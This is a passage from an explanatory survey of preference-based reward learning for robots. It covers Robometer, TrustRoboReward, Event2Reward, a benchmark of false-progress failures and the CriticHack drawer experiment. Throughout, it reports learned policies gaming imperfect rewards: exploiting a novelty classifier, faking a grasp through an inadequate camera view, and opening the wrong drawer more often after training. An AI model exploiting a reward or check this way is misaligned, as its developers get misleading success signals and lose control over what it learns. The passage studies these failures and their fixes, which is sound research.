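Optimising against the learned reward produces the missing examples. When the arm starts to spin, a person can rank the spinning run last, which gives the reward model information that no earlier run could have provided.

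In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared asking people for feedback throughout training with asking only at the start. When they asked only at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. They concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

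Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result. After the first round of training, they recorded ten runs of the latest policy and had the program compare them with each other and with the older runs. They then updated the reward and the policy, and repeated the process 50 times. Test error was very low, but the policies were poor. They call this a preliminary exploration, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why one worked better. Christiano and colleagues began with an untrained policy, used short clips and averaged several reward models, whereas Tien and colleagues began with a reward that was already wrong and a large set of old comparisons that supported it.

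Fresh queries still seem worthwhile, since they are the only remedy that doesn't require someone to foresee the failure. But on a real robot, the bad behaviour has to happen at least once before anyone can rank it, so the first attempts should take place in simulation or without a person in the chair.

Another option is to discourage the robot from leaving familiar states. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ranked states from new ones and subtracted a penalty from the reward for new ones. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, and the robot found ways to exploit the classifier too. The classifier stayed fixed while the robot trained, so one that kept learning might do better.

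### Fewer inputs, or a stated reason

Removing irrelevant inputs worked very well in Reacher, but someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant. Removing a relevant one recreates the hidden food problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to assess which features matter for a task, then requests new demonstrations targeting the features that the first demonstrations left unclear. This improved reward learning with simulated people. The method uses demonstrations, but a similar filter could be applied before ranking queries.

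People can also say why they prefer a run. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested the use of such reasons on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. In the task of picking up a cube, an ordinary reward model given camera images learned to rely on colour, so it was right in 83% of new comparisons with the usual colours but in 17% when the colours were swapped.

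Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and another network turns the run into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason,

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,$$

and a remainder. Training then requires the first part to explain the preference, and one version also requires the remainder to contribute equally to both runs. Colour should end up in the remainder, where it can't affect the ranking.

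When the models learned four tasks together from images, adding reasons raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 53% to 96%. When they received exact measurements instead of images, reasons raised it only from 71% to 77%. In a version with two tasks, ten times as many comparisons raised accuracy from 57% to 69% without reasons and from 73% to 91% with them. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

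A program supplied all the preferences and reasons in these tests, and for the cubes the reason was always correct. Real users may give a vague reason or none. They may also be mistaken, as in the study by Basu and colleagues, where many drivers were wrong about which driving style was their own. A user who names the wrong feature by mistake would steer the reward towards it.

Hwang and colleagues also found that accuracy on an unfamiliar task correlated at 0.92 with the resulting policy's success. A developer could therefore learn more from testing a reward model under changed conditions than from another set of similar runs. But the test's usefulness depends on which conditions the developer changes. Changing the spoon's colour, for example, would not have shown what the feeding robot would do once it moved past the mouth.

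## Robot reward models trained on large sets of comparisons

A reward model trained on rankings of feeding runs can't score a robot that opens drawers, so methods such as T-REX need a new network and new rankings for every task. Researchers have therefore begun to train general reward models, which take a video and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and score how well the robot carried it out. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 114 such methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

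Some early methods measured how closely a camera image matched a description of the finished task. Many newer ones take a vision-language model and train it further on videos of robots. The model can already recognise objects such as drawers and bananas, which helps with tasks that the videos don't cover.

Depending on the method, a reward model's score may estimate whether the task is finished, how much of it is done, which of two runs is better, or how much longer the robot needs. Training a model to score progress takes little labeling effort because the labels can be computed from the frame numbers of a successful recording. If the recording has $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, so the frame halfway through counts as 50% done.

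Failed recordings have no such labels. If the robot drops the banana on the way to the shelf and then fumbles for it, nobody can easily say whether the task is 20% or 50% done in the last frame. Comparing runs is easier, since this one is clearly worse than one that ended with the banana on the shelf.

### Robometer

*Robometer* combines progress labels with comparisons. Its dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including simulated and failed runs, as well as videos of people doing tasks by hand. The model starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a fairly small vision-language model. It takes an instruction and one or two videos and uses eight frames from each so that it can't treat a video's length as a sign of quality.

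Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}.$$

The progress loss trains the model to predict $t/T$ for each frame of a successful run. The prediction is a distribution over ten levels between 0 and 1, and its mean is the reward. The success loss trains a separate output to predict at each frame whether the task is finished. The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the better of two videos.

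In the Bradley–Terry models of Christiano and colleagues, each comparison directly changes the rewards of the two clips. Robometer instead uses a separate output to predict the preference from both videos at once. A comparison changes the progress scores only through the parts of the network that the preference and progress outputs share.

The researchers didn't ask people to compare these runs. They constructed the comparisons from the recordings in three ways:

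- **Success against failure.** The model receives two runs with the same instruction, and the label favours the one that got further. A run that puts the banana on the shelf beats one that drops it, even if nobody has scored the dropped run.
- **Wrong instruction.** The model receives runs of two different tasks but only one of the instructions. If the instruction concerns the banana, the banana run wins, and a run that opens a drawer gets a progress label of 0 throughout, however well it opens the drawer.
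- **Rewound video.** Part of a successful run plays forwards and then backwards, so the banana approaches the shelf and moves away again. The label favours the normal version, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured rank correlation with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 at ordering failed, mediocre and successful runs of the same task. If there were no ties, it ordered 82% of the pairs correctly. RoboReward, a model that grades runs from 1 to 5, scored 0.50, and RoboDopamine, which predicts changes in progress, scored 0.45. RoboDopamine normally also receives a picture of the goal, but it didn't have one in this test.

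Robometer's lead over RoboReward comes more from its data than from its method. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. The researchers also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed.

| Training | Rank correlation between runs | Correlation with time within successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, but no failed runs | 0.54 | 0.95 |
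| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Comparisons greatly improved the ordering of runs, even when the comparisons came only from wrong instructions and rewound videos. The last column hardly changed, so a test on successful runs alone would not have shown the improvement. A smaller network without the pretrained vision-language model scored only 0.01 at ordering runs.

Robometer's rewards also helped robots learn. On a real arm, up to 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% on one task, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't rise with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each rate comes from 20 attempts, so the first comparison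 is 17 successes against 11. In two further tasks, policies trained on a fixed mixture of good and poor recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often on average with Robometer as with the best alternative.

### When a model does the ranking

A vision-language model can also replace the human ranker. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, uses the model to pick which of two camera images is closer to the goal, then trains a reward for that task on the answers. Liang and colleagues also list a newer method that learns from ranked lists, using Plackett–Luce instead of Bradley–Terry.

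Such labels are cheap, but the reward model may learn the labelling model's mistakes. Some of these mistakes show up as contradictions between labels. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label robot videos in two ways, by grading each run from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better of two runs. In 20% of the pairs, it chose the run it had graded lower. A reward model trained on both kinds of label would get conflicting training signals for those pairs.

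Their repair keeps the comparisons and changes the grades as little as possible. It puts the runs in order from worst to best according to the comparisons, then finds new grades $s'_i$ that never fall along this order:

$$\min_{s'} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (s'_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le \dots \le s'_m.$$

To compute the solution, the algorithm replaces two consecutive grades with their average wherever the second is lower than the first. It repeats this until the grades never decrease, then rounds them to whole numbers.

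| Run, from worst to best by comparison | Original grade | Average where needed | Repaired grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After the repair, no grade in the training data contradicts a comparison. The procedure guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the new grades are right. For example, runs A and D now have the same grade, although A won their comparison. The researchers trust the comparisons more than the grades because the comparisons matched human experts' rankings better.

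Training on consistent labels improved the model but didn't make it fully consistent. On new videos, its grades agreed with its own comparisons 72% of the time, compared with 57% for RoboReward and 68% for GPT-5-mini.

All the original labels came from one model, and some contradicted each other, so the repair did not remove any person's opinion. The same repair would be riskier with answers from several people. If one banana user had supplied the grades and the other the comparisons, the repair would have treated their disagreement about shelves as an error and changed the first user's grades to match the second user's comparisons.

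### Better usually means closer to finished

In most of these datasets, the better run is the one that came closer to completing the instruction. If the instruction is "put the banana on a shelf", clean runs to the top shelf and the bottom shelf both end with a progress of 1. The labels don't record that one user would be pleased with the first and annoyed by the second. A user can write "top shelf" in the instruction, but the model still doesn't learn what people want when they don't specify a shelf.

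These models mostly do not represent disagreement between people. Robometer's predicted distribution over progress can have two peaks, but nothing in its training labels would make those peaks correspond to different users, and the model averages the distribution into one number. Freeform Preference Learning is an exception, since it has people compare runs on criteria they name themselves.

The labels also leave out many preferences that nearly everyone shares. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with people who had watched real robots and scored each run from 0 to 100. They measured how often a model put two runs of the same task in the same order as the person did, where guessing would give 50%. The three models agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, a little over 60% for turning objects or pouring, and between 52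 and 62% for using tools. People probably also agree less with each other about complicated tasks, which may explain some of this decline.

Tian and colleagues' examples are harder to explain that way. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the predicted reward kept rising because the lid was still approaching the table. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup, and the scores from two of the models kept rising while nuts fell outside the plate. A user would rank these runs below careful ones.

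Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which is mostly successful runs. Researchers often discard failures, and dangerous ones are hard to collect. Reversed or altered recordings of successes are a poor substitute, since a video of a lid moving backwards doesn't show what a collision looks like. Tian and colleagues found that adding videos of real failures to one model's prompt improved its agreement with people.

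Robometer wasn't among the three models, and its data include many real failures as well as some human scores. But when a comparison pairs a success with a failure, the label reflects only the outcome, so a robot that puts the lid on the table after hitting the bowl may count as a success.

### Comparing moments instead of whole runs

A comparison of two whole runs also doesn't show where the worse one went wrong. A robot may carry a cup most of the way to a shelf, drop it, pick it up and finish the task. The run deserves a high rank, but the drop was a setback. A progress label of $t/T$ doesn't show the setback either, because it keeps rising while the cup lies on the table.

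Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, compare moments within the same run instead. People and a vision-language model mark where progress stalls, falls or recovers. For a dropped cup, the only claim is that the robot has made less progress while the cup is on the table than just before the drop or after the recovery. If $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the predicted progress at those two moments, a moment $t$ in between adds the penalty

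$$\left[\max\left(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + 0.1\right)\right]^2.$$

For example, with $p_a = 0.6$ and $p_r = 0.65$, a prediction of 0.55 while the cup is on the table adds a small penalty, and a prediction of 0.5 or less adds none. The margin of 0.1 shrinks when the predictions are close to zero. This method doesn't require anyone to decide how much progress was lost when the cup was dropped.

The robot receives the usual reward for finishing the task, plus a term for each change in predicted progress:

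$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for the first prediction, as long as the prediction after the end is set to zero. Every run from the same starting point gets the same total adjustment, so wrong predictions shouldn't change which policy is best. They can still slow learning by rewarding bad moves.

Nie and colleagues tested which kind of training data gives the most useful progress scores. All the reward models started from the same network. One continued training on progress labels alone, another added comparisons of successful and failed runs, and another added comparisons of moments. The last two used the same extra recordings. The researchers then trained policies for four simulated tasks, with five attempts per task, and measured the average success rate over all of training and at the end.

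| Data used to train the reward model | Average success during training | Success at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Progress labels and comparisons of whole runs | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Progress labels and comparisons of moments | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Comparisons of moments only | 8.3% | 17.9% |

The model trained on comparisons of whole runs picked the successful run in 95% of new pairs, averaged over ten tasks, but it was no more useful for training a policy than a model trained without comparisons. The reinforcement learner used the model's progress scores, while the accurate comparisons came from a separate output, as in Robometer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparisons of whole runs are useless for training. In a Bradley–Terry model that sums rewards over time, training on these comparisons would have changed the rewards.

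The results also varied a lot between attempts, especially for the model trained on whole runs. Still, comparisons of moments gave the highest average on each of the four tasks. With the same mixture of recordings but no penalty, average success during training fell to 19.1%, so the extra recordings alone don't explain the improvement.

The last row of the table illustrates that comparisons don't set the scale of a reward. Without progress labels, the model was the best at predicting that progress fell after a setback. Its scores were often in the right order, but they typically differed by only 0.002 within a run, which was too little to influence a robot that also received a reward of 1 for finishing.

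On real robots, Nie and colleagues' full model did better than Robometer after both had adapted to each task with the same ten recordings. Policies trained for 30 minutes with the full model succeeded 60% of the time on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 38% using Robometer. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90% and 82%. Marking the events in the new recordings took about a minute per task, although the full model had already learned from a much larger annotated collection.

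### Separating success from its usual signs

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark from situations where a robot seems to make progress but doesn't. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. All the failures happened while a learned policy was in control, so none are artificial. The videos include four sets of contrasts:

- **Movement without effect.** A robot wipes the table but the stain remains, or presses a switch that doesn't flip. A run that achieves the effect should score higher.
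- **A broken constraint.** The robot picks up and places an object smoothly, but it is the wrong object or the wrong place. A run that follows the instruction should score higher.
- **A lost achievement.** The robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. The score should fall.
- **A missing view.** The camera doesn't show whether the task succeeded. The model should report that it can't tell, or at least become less certain.

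They tested 27 models, including 19 made for robots and seven general vision-language models. The table gives results for a few of them and for a clock that scores each frame only by elapsed time. A fall is a moment when the robot loses progress.

| Model | Correlation with time in successful runs | Rank correlation of final scores | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
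| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The clock gets a perfect score on the measure in the first column, which researchers often use to evaluate progress models. On successful runs, time and progress rise together, so this measure can't distinguish between them.

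No model in the table detected half of the falls. RoboReward's five grades were too coarse to register most changes. Flora-Rewarder found the most falls, but five out of six of the falls it reported weren't real. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, was usually right when it reported a fall, but it missed three quarters of the real falls.

Final scores were more useful. For each task, the researchers checked whether the run with the highest final score had also completed the most of the task. This was true at least three quarters of the time for three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. When Robometer or RoboReward ranked all the runs, complete successes were about twice as common in the top tenth as in the full set. RoboReward was therefore good at identifying successful runs, even though it barely detected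 setbacks.

When scoring during a run, models had the most trouble with broken constraints. General models detected dropped objects fairly often but were much worse at detecting misplaced ones. Misplacement is harder to detect because it looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction, while a drop looks like a setback in any task. Robot-specific models did somewhat better on misplaced objects, but each still missed at least half of the falls in progress that followed a wrong placement.

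More than a third of the single-camera views didn't fully show whether the task had succeeded, and none of the models could indicate that a view was inadequate. Additional cameras helped models that could take several views as separate inputs. In OpenAI's early experiment, the robot that only appeared to grasp an object also exploited an inadequate camera view.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The benchmark only scores recorded runs. *CriticHack* trains a robot on such scores and tests whether training makes the errors more common. The simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of several, and its only reward is Robometer's estimate of whether it has succeeded. As a control, the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task progress.

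| Reward | Change in success | Change in runs that failed by opening the wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy had started at 17% success and 14% wrong-drawer failures. A developer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer. When three of the policies trained with each reward ran on a real arm, success also rose with both rewards, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer and only to 10% with the simulator's record.

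The usual accuracy test also didn't reveal the problem. Robometer scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time, but most failed runs achieve very little and are easy to recognise. When the robot fails by using the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than chance.

Reward misidentification usually involves a policy that finds behaviour missing from the ranked data. Here the original policy was already opening the wrong drawer, and training only had to make this more common. The researchers explain why with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. If $\pi_0(\xi)$ is the original probability of a run and $r(\xi)$ its reward, the best policy under this penalty has

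$$\pi(\xi) \propto \pi_0(\xi)\, e^{r(\xi)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With a strong penalty, any kind of run whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. As a rough illustration, suppose every run got the average score of its kind, and $\beta$ were 0.5. Successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, at the expense of runs that achieved little. Robometer doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only has to score it above the robot's other failures.

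The researchers used this reasoning to predict results before training. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar decoy cube nearby. They tried three arrangements and predicted that Robometer's rewards would encourage stacking the decoy in only one. In that arrangement, the share of runs that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% after training. In the other two, it fell from 18% to zero. A developer can run the same check by recording runs of the original policy, labelling the mistakes, and comparing the average reward for those mistakes with the average for the runs they could replace.

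The researchers found that Robometer gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle drawer even when the instruction named the upper one. This may be because the wrong-instruction comparisons in its training data come from different tasks. The model can often find the right video by recognising the type of task, and it seldom has to tell one drawer from another in the same scene. The researchers recommend training on runs where the robot does the right thing to the wrong object.

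They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and redraws the images, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer therefore no longer raises the score. Under this reward, the original policy's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's record. The fix handles moved objects but wouldn't detect a spilled drink or a frightened user.

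### Picking a run and training on the score

Choosing among finished runs requires less of a reward model than training a policy with it. Suppose a robot has made five attempts to put away a banana, and a model selects the best recording. The model only needs to rank a good run first. It doesn't matter whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, or whether the model detected a setback halfway through. Because the selected run is already recorded, a person can also watch it before anyone uses it.

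A policy in training needs useful scores for individual steps or for many kinds of failure, and it produces new attempts in response to those scores. Scoring errors that rarely appear in a small set of attempts then matter much more. If 1% of a robot's attempts get an undeserved top score, a set of five contains such an attempt about 5% of the time, and a set of 500 almost always contains one. In *CriticHack*, each training run had 5,040 attempts. Training also makes the behaviour that earned the undeserved score more likely on the next attempt, while selecting the best attempt from a set doesn't change the policy.

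The difference is one of degree, since choosing the best of thousands of runs also favours those that the reward wrongly scores highly. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a model first on selection and on rejecting known bad behaviour, then on small controlled changes to a policy, and finally in full training. Even selection fails when the model can't detect the relevant difference. When one run opens the middle drawer and another opens the drawer above it, Robometer picks the right run not much more often than chance.
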